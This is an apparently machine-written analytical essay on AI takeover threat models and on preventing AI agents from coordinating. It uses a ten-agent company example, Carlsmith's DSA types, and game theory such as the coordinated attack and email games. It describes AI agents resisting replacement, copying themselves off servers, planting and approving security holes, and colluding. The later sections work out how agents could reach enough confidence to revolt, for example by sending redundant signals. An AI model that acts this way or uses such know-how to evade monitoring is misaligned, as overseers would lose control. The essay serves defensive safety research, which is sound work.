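# Preventing AI systems from being in a position to coordinate, as a defence against takeover

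## Takeover by one AI, by several acting together, and by many acting separately

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, so that people can no longer correct them. Much of the early writing on the subject described one extremely capable system doing this alone. But an organisation can run many AI agents (AI systems that make plans and carry them out) at once, and a group of agents might manage together what none of them could manage separately. One proposed defence for cases where a group could take over but no single AI could is to prevent the agents from coordinating, whatever they want. This means denying them channels to communicate, memory that outlasts a task, knowledge of one another, and reasons to trust one another.

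Suppose ten AI agents do most of a company's technical work. Some write the code, some review it for security holes, and the rest run the servers. If one agent turned on the company, the others would stop it. A reviewer would spot a hole that a coding agent had planted, or an agent on the servers would cut off a reviewer that was copying out passwords. If all ten turned on it, nobody could stop them, because the staff see the code and servers mostly through these agents.

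Taking over one company would not amount to taking over the world. So suppose also that this company develops advanced AI, and that enough governments and other firms depend on its servers that whoever controlled the servers would very probably gain control of everything else.

### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

AI agents would take over mostly by resisting shutdown, misreporting what they can do, copying themselves off the machines they run on, taking resources nobody gave them, or helping other AIs do these things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), says that an agent has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in such ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. He prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" as a name for the end state, because "takeover" suggests one joint effort, and many AIs with different aims could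 end up holding all the power while still fighting and trading among themselves. That seems right, so "takeover" has to cover AIs that act separately as well as those that conspire.

When the company voluntarily lets ten agents run its servers, it has not lost control in Carlsmith's sense. But a later seizure of power becomes much easier, because agents that already do the security work have fewer defences to get past.

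An AI in a position to take over is usually said to have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Another 2025 essay by Carlsmith, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, quotes the definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an AI has a DSA always depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might no longer be enough. So whether the tenth agent has a DSA depends partly on the other nine, and it could gain one without changing itself if they got weaker or changed sides.

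In practice a DSA is also a matter of degree. Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which would very probably work, from attempts that have a real but modest chance. An agent with a one-in-five chance of winning has to consider what happens to agents that try and fail, which an agent that is nearly certain to win can ignore.

### Four types of advantage

In 2024 Carlsmith distinguished four types of decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which differ in how many agents have to go rogue and how closely they have to coordinate.

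An agent has a unilateral DSA if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. By assumption, none of the ten agents in the example has one, but that could change. If an agent on the servers could quietly start a thousand copies of itself, or improve itself faster than the others could react, the other nine might no longer be much of an obstacle.

A set of agents has a coordination DSA if its members are able to coordinate and would succeed at takeover by doing so. The ten agents would succeed if they coordinated, but it is still unclear whether they can, or how small a group would be enough. A coding agent that plants a security hole, a reviewer that approves it and a server agent that deploys the code might be enough. In that case, preventing the full group of ten from coordinating would not help much, and the company would have to prevent every such trio from coordinating.

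Takeover might also happen without a joint plan. There is a short-term correlation DSA if some set of agents would disempower practically all humans by all seeking power in problematic ways within a fairly short period, even without coordinating. For example, an outside attack might lock the company's staff out of their accounts for a day. Each agent separately concludes that nobody is watching and gives itself access it should not have, and by evening people have lost control of the code, the reviews and the servers. Carlsmith had larger shocks in mind, such as a war or a natural disaster, which would change the incentives of many agents at once. One agent's visible attempt to take power could also change them. Other agents might judge that their own chances had improved or that its capture would leave them worse placed, or they might want a share if it won. Coordinated and uncoordinated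 takeover are hard to tell apart in this case, because agents that join a rebellion in progress are working together without having arranged it.

A long-term correlation DSA is the same condition over a longer period. For example, one of the ten AIs copies itself to rented servers abroad in January and another does so in July, without either knowing about the other. People may be able to find the January copy and recover within six months, but probably not within a few days. The extra time makes this type of DSA easier to prevent than the short-term type. If people fail to prevent it, however, it is more worrying, because even loosely matched misbehaviour spread over months is then enough to disempower them.

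Carlsmith granted that "strategic advantage" is a stretch for agents with no common strategy. Distinguishing the types is still useful, because a defence against one may not work against another. Cutting the ten agents off from one another can remove a coordination DSA but leaves a correlation DSA largely intact. It would stop only those agents that would have acted after seeing another agent act, and not otherwise.

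### Would succeed, and able to try

A group of AI agents could have enough combined power to beat everyone else but no way to form a plan together. The company relies on nine agents to hold back the tenth, and this reliance gives the ten agents more combined power than anybody who would oppose them. Whether anything other than AI agents could do the job is a separate dispute. If a joint attempt would need a channel that people don't monitor or can't read, and the ten have no such channel, then they have no coordination DSA, even though they would win if they coordinated.

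The defence aims at that gap. If people can take away the option to coordinate, the combined power of the ten is no longer enough for a takeover by joint plan. Carlsmith wrote in his essay *option control* (November 2024) that where powerful agents guard against one another, an option to coordinate is itself an option to take over. He considered the dynamics of AI coordination a neglected research area at the time, and thought preventing coordination might be an important line of defence against AIs only somewhat more capable than people. He was much more doubtful about using it against highly superintelligent ones.

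Suppose the company's engineers have closed every channel the ten agents could use to coordinate. The company's safety then depends on those channels staying closed. Carlsmith uses "vulnerability condition" for any situation in which AIs would have dangerous options if people stopped working to restrict them, and he notes that anyone who prevents powerful agents from coordinating is vulnerable to failures in that effort. An engineer who sets up a shared log file to help with debugging might give the ten agents a coordination DSA in an afternoon, with no change in any of the agents. Whether they used it would depend on what they wanted and what they expected to gain.

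### Option control and motivation control

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. People use both against theft when they lock their shops and teach their children that stealing is wrong. At the company, training the reviewers to care about honest review is motivation control, and removing the shared log is option control. Carlsmith complains that writers on AI alignment have focused too much on the extremes, either AIs that could be trusted with any amount of power or safeguards that would hold however bad the AI's motives were. Keeping agents from coordinating can be useful well short of either extreme. If the restrictions make a conspiracy difficult and likely to fail, safety depends less on the agents having good motives.

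An AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes several ways to change each. Carlsmith's earlier essay on power-seeking adds a third factor, the AI's own model of the world, because an agent cannot weigh an option it doesn't know about. Hiding from a reviewer which other agents exist therefore limits its options, just as disconnecting a cable does.

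Option control, like motivation control, can make agents unwilling to coordinate, and it can also make them unable to. Carlsmith divides it into restricting rogue options, by removing them or making them less likely to succeed, and shaping incentives in other ways, such as making cooperation with people more attractive by the AI's own standards. A better reward for honest work, for example, gives an agent a reason not to conspire, but leaves it able to do so and doesn't change its underlying values.

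Take a reviewer that has just received an invitation from a coding agent to pass a planted hole. In the framework that Carlsmith proposes, its choice depends on how likely the plot is to succeed and on four attitudes:

- how satisfied it is with carrying on as normal
- how much it wants the power on offer
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how much it dislikes the outcome if the plot fails

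People can change the situation so that the reviewer has less reason to join the conspiracy. If the company sometimes sends fake invitations as tests, the reviewer has to consider that this one may be fake. If the conspirators have different aims and must divide whatever they win, each stands to gain less. A credible reward for reporting the invitation makes staying honest more attractive.

A reviewer that declines for such reasons is unwilling but still able. If all ten are in that position, on a strict reading they do have a coordination DSA, and the company is relying on their calculations to favour declining every time. Distrust is harder to classify. If the agents would like a deal but cannot assure one another that they would keep it, there may be no deal for them to make, and "unable" seems the better word. If they could give such assurances but each still expects to do better by reporting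 the others, they are unwilling. An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart, since the ten agents go on working in both.

### Counting agents that run from one model

All ten might be copies of one model, running on the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. In that case, it is unclear whether they count as ten agents or one.

Carlsmith has given two answers. In 2024 he tended to treat running copies as a single agent if they shared a lineage and worked towards the same impartially specified outcome, meaning one that makes no reference to who pursues it. An example is more forests in the world, as opposed to more power for me. Clones of an altruist would therefore be one agent, while clones of an egoist would be many. Newly trained successors with the same goals would also be part of the single agent. On this view, if the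 ten are copies with a shared goal of this kind, the company faces a unilateral DSA and there is no coordination between agents to prevent.

By 2025 Carlsmith wondered whether a simpler rule was better, one that counts each copy of the weights as a separate AI. This again gives ten agents. He admits that the rule has odd results. A single chatbot conversation may draw on several copies, and it feels strange to say that the user talked to several agents. And if one copy escapes and multiplies, and the copies take over, he is still inclined to call the takeover unilateral, because the loss of control began with one AI.

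When studying coordination, it makes more sense to count copies of an AI that run separately as separate agents. The danger is the same however they are counted, but an analyst who treats ten copies as one agent may forget that, unlike a single running copy, they have to find one another and pass information. People can interfere with this, for instance by monitoring what the copies send one another.

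Copies of one model are more likely than other agents to share long-term goals, in which case they can cooperate without first striking a bargain. This doesn't hold if each copy wants power for itself in particular. Copies are also likely to be misaligned together, meaning that if one has aims its designers did not intend, the others probably have the same aims. A rogue coding agent is therefore more likely to meet an honest reviewer if the reviewer comes from another developer with notably different training methods. The two models' misalignment would probably still be somewhat correlated, since different companies train their models with similar techniques.

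### Somewhat-superhuman AIs and superintelligent agents

How hard it is to keep ten agents from coordinating depends heavily on how capable they are. A somewhat-superhuman AI is better than people at many tasks, but people can still largely understand and check what it does. Carlsmith defines a superintelligent agent as one that is vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where there is room to be better. This definition sets a minimum, and far more capable systems may be possible.

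It isn't clear that adding more agents would make a group as capable as a single superintelligence. Carlsmith borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If Microsoft, or all of Brazil, had tried to play Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, before computers were good at the game, it would probably not have done much better than its best single player. Ten somewhat-superhuman agents that pool their work may run into the same limit on some tasks. On others, large numbers of fast, cheap copies might achieve a lot, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much of a strategic advantage a superintelligence would have over them.

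Whether people can follow the agents' plans matters most for coordination. Carlsmith calls a plan for gaining power a superhuman strategy if people could not have come up with it, or if they could not recognise it as a problem while it was under way. Nobody will have blocked a plan that nobody thought of, but an attentive engineer may still catch it in progress. If the ten agents are somewhat superhuman, a coding agent might mark its code in a way no engineer had imagined, but an engineer who read the code could still notice something odd. If the agents are superintelligent, the engineer might read every line and notice nothing unusual.

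Actual systems may not fit either level exactly. Carlsmith expects AIs short of superintelligence to have uneven abilities, so one of the ten could be far better than any human at programming but only a little better than people at most other things. Its overseers might understand its English messages to the other agents but miss whatever it put in the code.

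## Why AIs that check one another might also take over together

An engineer who can read every line of a superintelligent agent's code and still miss what it is doing needs help from something that reads code better. The obvious candidate is another superintelligent agent, but an agent strong enough to help might also be strong enough to join in. Carlsmith set out most of the reasoning in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and the rest in his later notes on option control. It comes to five steps:

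1. Only other superintelligent agents can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).
2. People who build such agents will therefore rely on them to check one another.
3. Agents strong enough to check one another could take over if they joined forces.
4. So if the agents have the option to coordinate, they have an option to take over.
5. If people remove that option, the agents go back to checking one another, and people stay in control.

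### Whether it takes a superintelligent agent to stop one

Carlsmith calls the first step the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis, where SI stands for superintelligent. For example, a company attacked by a superintelligent hacker might need a superintelligent agent to run its security. Someone whose superintelligent assistant does work that no human understands might need another such agent to supervise it. A country facing an army run by AIs might need an AI-run army of its own.

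The hypothesis is false if something else can do these jobs, such as an AI system that isn't an agent. A program that takes in code and prints a list of security holes makes no plans, so it can't conspire, even if it finds holes far better than any human. It might replace the company's reviewers. But someone still has to decide which warnings matter and act on them, and if the program prints thousands an hour, the company will be tempted to give that job to an agent.

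Ordinary tools can help too, if people can verify that they work as intended. A network link built to carry data in only one direction does so however clever the agent at the other end is. Engineers can also prove mathematically that software has certain properties, but the proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. A superintelligent agent might find a way in that doesn't involve any of them.

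In some fields, defence may be so much easier than attack that a weaker party can hold out, but computer security might not be one of them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that it favours the attacker when both sides invest little, though it may favour the defender when both invest a lot. If the company's servers have a hundred security holes, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the defender will have patched the one the attacker found only one time in a hundred. If the defender finds ninety and the attacker finds ten, the chance that the defender has patched all ten is still only about one in three. A defender who patches nearly every hole is fairly safe, but finding that many may take a very capable AI.

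Human work is the remaining exception, and Carlsmith counts work by detailed computer emulations of human brains as human work, if anyone ever builds them. Unassisted people are slow and expensive. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs five bad actions to escape, while its overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent. If the escape took a thousand actions, the overseers would have about a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one, but the check would come too late if the AI took all thousand overnight, before the reviewer started work.

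By 2025 Carlsmith had a more specific view. He expects that blocking a superintelligent agent's options will take superhuman help of some kind, both to anticipate its plans and to spot them in progress. But that help might come from weaker or more specialised AIs, working together and with people, rather than from another superintelligent agent. Such an arrangement could be slow and expensive and still be worth having, because even occasional access to superhuman advice that people can trust would be a large advantage.

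If that works, the company can oversee its strongest agents without relying on any agent it has reason to fear, and the argument stops at step 1. If it doesn't, people have to use potentially scheming AIs to watch other potentially scheming AIs, which Carlsmith calls "extremely dicey".

He thinks that if AI development continues unabated, people will probably at some point build an agent that only other powerful AI agents can hold back, though he has not claimed that the hypothesis is established. In his notes he called the stronger hypothesis about superintelligent agents worryingly plausible but not fully obvious. He takes the same view of the claim that nobody could keep superintelligent agents from coordinating, so he doesn't rule out the defence even for them.

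### From checking one another to joining forces

People can set agents to check one another only if several agents of comparable strength exist at the same time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when they would. The first AI to become strong enough prepares an attack on its potential rivals and carries it out as soon as it can. A second AI survives if it has its defences ready before the attack comes. So the first AI ends up alone when

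attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development runs behind the first's. Take all the times in days. If the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the first AI is practically certain to end up alone. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. The model assumes that the first AI wants power and is free to pursue it, so these figures are for a bad case. Still, a company whose best agent is two months ahead of all others may have nothing to check it with. It then faces a unilateral DSA, and keeping agents apart doesn't help.

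Suppose instead that several strong agents exist, and that only agents B, C and D stop agent A from taking over. The four could then take over together without combining their strength, because B, C and D would only have to let A proceed. A reviewer that can only raise an alarm can help A only by staying silent, but that may be all the help A needs if step 1 is right.

Step 3 fails if people keep enough power that doesn't depend on the agents. For example, if the company's staff can cut the electricity to the servers by hand, and the agents can't prevent this or run elsewhere, ten agents acting together would still lose. This is another reason to look for exceptions to step 1, because a verified tool or a human guard that cannot by itself hold back a superintelligent agent may still make a joint attempt less likely to succeed.

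People already live with groups that could seize power if all their members agreed to, as the officers of a national army often could. Carlsmith suggests asking how much our comfort with such groups depends on their members' values, how much on other factors, and whether those factors would apply to AIs. Officers have families and fear prison, and AIs may have no equivalent of either. Officers also risk being reported if they sound out a colleague about a coup. AIs could face the same risk, and people can increase it by controlling how the AIs communicate.

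One reader of *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* objected that such reasoning is hopeless without careful study of existing models. The reader pointed out that nobody worries about phone assistants coordinating to give everyone wrong directions to the grocery store. Someone replied that phone assistants can't coordinate in threatening ways, and that by the time AIs can, people may know enough about how they work not to worry. That may turn out to be right, but it would require understanding what the agents want, and until people do, the option to coordinate remains a danger.

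### When some of the agents side with people

Some of the agents might refuse to join a takeover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population survives, about a tenth of the AIs in it will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are probably better off in the second case, because they might survive with a critical mass of aligned AIs even if most are not.

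This works only if the chances are largely independent. If the company's ten agents are copies of one model, the overall chance is roughly ten per cent, the same as for a single agent. Buying agents from several developers would only partly solve the problem.

How much a friendly minority helps also depends on how many agents a takeover needs. Suppose the chances are independent and the company has four coding agents, three reviewers and three server agents. If a takeover needs all ten, then the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and otherwise at least one agent would refuse. If a takeover needs only one agent of each type, the friendly agents can block it only by filling one of the three jobs completely. The chance of that is about one in five hundred. The company could improve its odds by requiring all three reviewers to approve every change. The chance that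 it employs a full set of potential conspirators would then fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 73 per cent. (Even a full set might not conspire, since a misaligned agent can have other reasons to refuse.)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that people could keep some influence if most AIs are not aligned, much as small states gain influence by joining alliances. But rival powers have often made deals at a third party's expense. European states that had fought one another for centuries divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, and an African kingdom with a European ally could not count on that ally to protect it.

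The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally band together against people, since people build them and each starts out in somebody's service. That should make such an alliance less likely at first, but the effect would weaken as the AIs grew stronger and people did not. An alliance of people and all but one of the AIs might well defeat the remaining AI. The next such alliance would need people less, and eventually the human members would be a burden to whichever side they were on. AIs competing for human support might also find it easier to make promises than to keep them.

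The African example weakens the argument from alliances more than the argument from aligned AIs. An aligned AI would not abandon people once they stopped being useful, though it could still lose. If the misaligned nine-tenths could coordinate, they might defeat the rest or force a settlement on them. Cutting the communication channels between agents would keep that majority disorganised, but it would also stop the aligned ones from warning one another about a plot.

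Having many AIs also brings dangers other than conspiracy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in wars between AIs, and concede that if such wars were likely enough, a single AI with a ten per cent chance of being aligned might be safer. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is pessimistic even about superintelligent AIs that remain under human control. It argues that people could survive a handful of them in the hands of a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human has yet thought of. On that view, people may eventually need AIs to coordinate, and a permanent ban would rule that out.

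### Agents that never cooperate

Step 5 claims too much. Even if no agent could coordinate with any other, people could still lose control in several ways:

- One agent becomes strong enough to take over without help from other AIs, perhaps with human accomplices.
- One agent seeks power, and the agents whose job is to stop it fail to do so, each for its own reasons.
- Many agents seek power separately, faster than people can recover from each attempt.
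- People give AIs so much work and authority that they cannot take it back, although no agent set out to seize it.

The second case arises because a checking agent can aid a takeover just by failing to object. Suppose a reviewer approves everything because it has found that approvals earn good ratings. A rogue coding agent could then get harmful code past the reviewer without ever communicating with it. Preventing coordination therefore restores the check only if each agent would check properly on its own.

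When agents seek power separately, the risk of takeover depends heavily on how quickly people recover. Suppose each of ten agents breaks away at random about once for every year of normal work, and people lose control for good if three are loose at once. If people need a week to catch an agent and repair the damage, the chance that at least three are loose at any given moment is less than one in a thousand. If they need three months, it is about one in three. Faster detection and repair would therefore reduce the risk a great deal, while closing channels between the agents would not change it.

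In practice, takeover attempts might happen close together. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* quotes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's description of a "correlated automation failure". In his scenario, a shock such as a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures add to the disturbance, so more systems face conditions unlike those they trained on and also begin to fail. AIs that had behaved well in order to gain influence now care more about having influence after the catastrophe than about keeping on good terms with existing institutions, so they stop behaving well.

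The agents in this story don't need to contact one another. One reader of the essay thought that almost any outside event might prompt enough agents to start seeking power as soon as they noticed it. The company could try to hide such events from its agents, but agents that run the servers will notice an attack on the servers, and hiding it would make them worse at their work. Carlsmith therefore considers a short-term correlation DSA harder to avoid than a coordination DSA.

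Another reader suspected that the most likely near-term failure begins before any set of AIs is in a position to take over. Growing AI capability might first select against meaningful human control. For example, a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and its managers may respond by dropping the approvals. AIs would become able to take over later, as a result. At the company with ten agents, this might begin when a manager gives the server agents permanent access because a project is late, and someone monitoring the agents' messages would find nothing wrong.

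## What a group of AIs needs in order to coordinate

Collusion is coordination between AI agents against the interests of the people they work for, and it can be hard to tell from teamwork. An engineer reading the ten agents' messages will mostly find ordinary work. The coding agents tell the reviewers what they have changed, the reviewers send back complaints, and the server agents ask everyone to wait while they restart a machine. The company bought several agents so that they could work together like this. But a coding agent might also tell a reviewer to skip a file because another program generated it, which saves the reviewer an hour if it is true and may hide a security hole if it is not.

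A better test for collusion than secrecy is whether the staff would object to an arrangement if they understood it, because agents make many small arrangements that nobody bothers to report. Suppose a reviewing agent goes easy on a coding agent whose changes are quick to approve, and the coding agent keeps sending it such changes, because both are rated higher for finishing early. The staff would object, so this is collusion, even though neither agent is seeking power.

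Honest teamwork and a joint takeover both need a plan, a way to share it and some confidence that the others will do their part. Removing all of these would also make the agents useless as a team, so people have to look for things that a takeover needs but ordinary work doesn't.

### Joint action and lasting alliances

To attempt a takeover together, the ten agents would generally need:

- goals that a single takeover could serve
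- some way of telling which other agents are willing
- a common plan, with a moment to act
- enough confidence that the others will act
- secrecy until people can no longer stop them

To stay allies afterwards, they would also need a way to hold one another to whatever they had agreed.

AIs can coordinate even if their goals are quite different. If one coding agent wants computing power for its own mathematics and a server agent wants never to be trained again, both could get what they want once people lost control of the servers. If each wants sole control of the servers, at most one can have it, but they might still act together if each prefers its chances in the fight that would follow to carrying on as normal. A single joint action requires only that preference, whereas a lasting alliance requires a way to divide the gains that its members continue to prefer to fighting.

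Suppose next that nine of the agents would join a rebellion and one of the three reviewers is honest. A coding agent that needs a reviewer's help but can't tell which one is honest has a one-in-three chance of approaching that reviewer, which may report it. Agents rarely need to know whether a colleague is disloyal to do their ordinary work, so people lose little by making this hard to find out. Agents need less of this knowledge to join a rebellion already in progress, because those taking part have shown that they are willing.

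Ten willing agents can also fail because they act at different times. For example, if the server agents open a connection to the outside on Tuesday night but the program meant to use it doesn't start running until Wednesday afternoon, an engineer could notice the connection on Wednesday morning and close it. Even with a good plan and an agreed time, all ten may do nothing because each suspects that another will back out.

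The agents need secrecy for longer if they act slowly or if people can respond quickly. If the attempt takes a month, it has to stay hidden, or look like ordinary work, for most of that month. If it takes ten minutes, only the preparations have to stay hidden. The agents wouldn't need secrecy if people couldn't stop them even with a week's notice.

Enforcement matters after the agents have won. Suppose the three server agents now control the machines the other seven run on. They could delete the seven and keep everything. The takeover didn't require protection against this, but the seven may foresee it and refuse to join. To persuade them, the server agents could give each of them sole control of some machines before the attempt, so that nobody has to rely on promises.

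### When joining is worth the risk

How much confidence an agent needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that the plan works only if all ten agents join. Success is worth 10 to each agent, taking part in a failed attempt costs it 20, and staying out gives it 0. If p is the chance that all nine others join, then an agent that joins can expect

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

This is positive only if p is greater than 20/(10 + 20), or 2/3. More generally, the chance of success must exceed the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success.

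Now suppose that each agent joins with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all nine others join is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. That is well below 2/3, so each agent stays out, although every one of its partners would very probably have joined. For joining to be worthwhile, each agent would have to be about 96 per cent reliable, because 0.956⁹ is about 2/3. (Copies of one model may tend to make the same choice, in which case multiplying the probabilities makes success look less likely than it is.)

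This is encouraging for the company, but it depends heavily on the plan needing every agent. If one coding agent, one reviewer and one server agent are enough, each needs only two others to join. The chance that both do is 81 per cent, so joining is worthwhile. A plan for ten agents also becomes worth joining if it can succeed despite one refusal, because the chance that at least eight of the nine others join is about 77 per cent, which is above the threshold. This assumes that the agent that refuses tells no one about the plan.

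Whether an agent joins also depends on its payoffs. Suppose a coding agent thinks there is an even chance that the server agents will delete it after a successful takeover, and it counts deletion as a loss of 20. Success is then worth −5 to it on average, so it won't join, however sure it is that the others will. An agent that expects the company to replace it next week, and counts replacement as a loss of 10, needs only a one-in-three chance of success, so it would join at 39 per cent.

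Each agent's confidence in the others also depends on what it expects them to decide, and they are all reasoning about the same problem. If each starts out 90 per cent sure of every other agent and they all know this, each can work out that the others will stay out, and its confidence collapses. If each starts out 97 per cent sure, the chance that all nine others join is about 76 per cent. Each then has reason to join, which makes the others more confident. So the same ten agents, with the same goals, could end up either obeying or revolting, depending on how sure of each other they were at the start.

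Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, compares coordination among AIs to a human revolt or coup. Each AI obeys as long as it expects the others to side with people, because another AI would crush it if it rebelled. If each expects the others to rebel, none has much to fear from joining in. Christiano thinks a large shock could tip AIs from one state into the other, as could AIs telling one another that the time is right. He also expects obedience to become less stable as takeover gets easier, because fewer AIs would have to change sides before the rest followed. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the likelihood of such outcomes at tens of per cent.

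A revolt can also spread without everyone agreeing in advance. Suppose again that each agent has a 90 per cent chance of being willing, and that the agents act one after another, with the others watching. When five have acted, the sixth needs four more to follow it. The chance that all four are willing is just under 66 per cent, so the sixth narrowly decides against joining. When six have acted, the seventh needs three more. The chance is now 73 per cent, so it joins, and the remaining agents have even better reason to follow if they are willing. The hard part is getting the first six to act. People can make that harder by hiding the agents' actions from one another, which barely hinders their work when it doesn't depend on seeing those actions.

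### Why more confirmations may not help

Agents that can't watch one another could try to build confidence by exchanging messages. For decades, computer scientists have used the coordinated attack problem, a story about two generals, to show what can go wrong. In the version given in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army hold hills above a valley, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

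General A sends a messenger to General B proposing to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. But A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether A received the acknowledgement. A could acknowledge that as well, but then A wouldn't know whether B received it.

The generals cannot solve this by sending more messages. If no message arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so they can't attack together. Suppose seven delivered messages aren't enough but eight would be. Whoever sends the eighth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. Seven messages would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number of messages.

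The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages can complete the series.

Halpern and Moses discuss a puzzle in which the higher levels matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they themselves are. Both already knew that at least one was muddy, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because if she were clean, he would see no mud. After the announcement, she knows that if she were clean, Bob would realise at once that he was the muddy one. When he doesn't say so at the first question, she concludes that she is muddy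 too. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. If their father had told each of them privately, neither could have worked it out.

Similarly, a notice that all ten agents read in one place, each knowing that the others read it too, can help them coordinate more than the same words sent in ten private messages. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors base what they know on a shared memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. The log file that an engineer sets up for debugging would come close to this if all ten agents read it regularly. Preventing the agents from reading a common file could therefore be worthwhile even if they can still write to one another.

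### The electronic mail game

A lack of common knowledge can matter even to players who, unlike the two generals, will act on good odds without being certain, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. AI agents might be players of this kind. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain Rubinstein's result through the story of the generals, and their argument also applies to two of the company's agents.

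Suppose a coding agent and a server agent could take over together on any night when the monitoring system is off, which is half of all nights. Only the coding agent can see whether it is off. When it is off, the mail system notifies the server agent, sends back a confirmation, confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. The payoffs are the same as before, so each agent wants to be at least two-thirds sure that the monitoring is off and that the other will act before acting itself.

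1. If the server agent hears nothing, there is a 99 per cent chance that the monitoring is on. It stays out.
2. Suppose the coding agent sees that the monitoring is off but gets no confirmation. Either the notice got lost, or the notice arrived and the confirmation got lost. There is slightly more than an even chance that the notice got lost, in which case the server agent is staying out. So the coding agent stays out too.
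3. Suppose the server agent gets the notice but hears nothing after its confirmation goes out. There is slightly more than an even chance that the coding agent never got the confirmation and is staying out. So the server agent stays out.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations.

Neither agent ever acts, even when a hundred confirmations arrive and both are certain that the monitoring is off. A more reliable mail system wouldn't help, because some message eventually gets lost, and the agent waiting for it always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message failed.

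*Faulty Communication* extends the result to more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. The company's ten agents would be in a similar position if the coding agents had one channel, the reviewers another and the server agents a third, and no channel included all ten.

Timing can cause similar trouble even if every message arrives. Morris and Shin consider generals without synchronised clocks, whose messages arrive either instantly or after a very short delay. Each general loses heavily for every moment he attacks alone, so each prefers to wait until the other has probably started. No pair of waiting times suits both, so neither ever attacks. But computers in one company usually have synchronised clocks, so AI agents running on them could avoid the problem by naming a time to act.

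### Why high confidence can be enough

The agents in the electronic mail game could do much better with fewer messages. Suppose the mail system sends one notice and no confirmations. The coding agent acts whenever the monitoring is off, and the server agent acts whenever it gets the notice. When the coding agent acts, it is 99 per cent sure that the server agent will too, and it needs to be only two-thirds sure. When the server agent acts, it is certain that the coding agent will too. They succeed on 99 per cent of the nights when the monitoring is off. Morris and Shin show that neither side gains by departing from this kind of plan as long as messages fail rarely enough. With these payoffs, the plan holds even if a third of the notices get lost.

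The agents still don't have common knowledge that the monitoring is off, but they have something close enough. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker condition called common p-belief, where p is a probability. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) defines it for two individuals. An event is common p-belief if both believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both believe it to that degree, and so on. At each level, the conditions for the two individuals must hold together. A chain in which one individual probably believes that the other probably believes it, and so on, can hold almost always without the event ever being common p-belief.

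When the single notice arrives, it is common 0.99-belief that the monitoring is off. With automatic confirmations, the fact that the monitoring is off never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many confirmations arrive. In games with finitely many players and actions, if everyone strictly prefers to stick to a plan when the payoffs are common knowledge, they still do when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. For the two agents, p has to be at least 2/3, as in the joining rule. An unreliable channel therefore makes coordination harder but not impossible.

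A similar arrangement could work for all ten agents. Suppose a scheduling program sends each of them the signal to act, and 5 per cent of the signals get lost. An agent that gets the signal calculates that all nine others got it with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent, and does not act. If the program sends every signal twice, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. Even if half of all messages got lost, five copies of each signal would be enough. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion for two players, who can coordinate without having close to common knowledge if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough.

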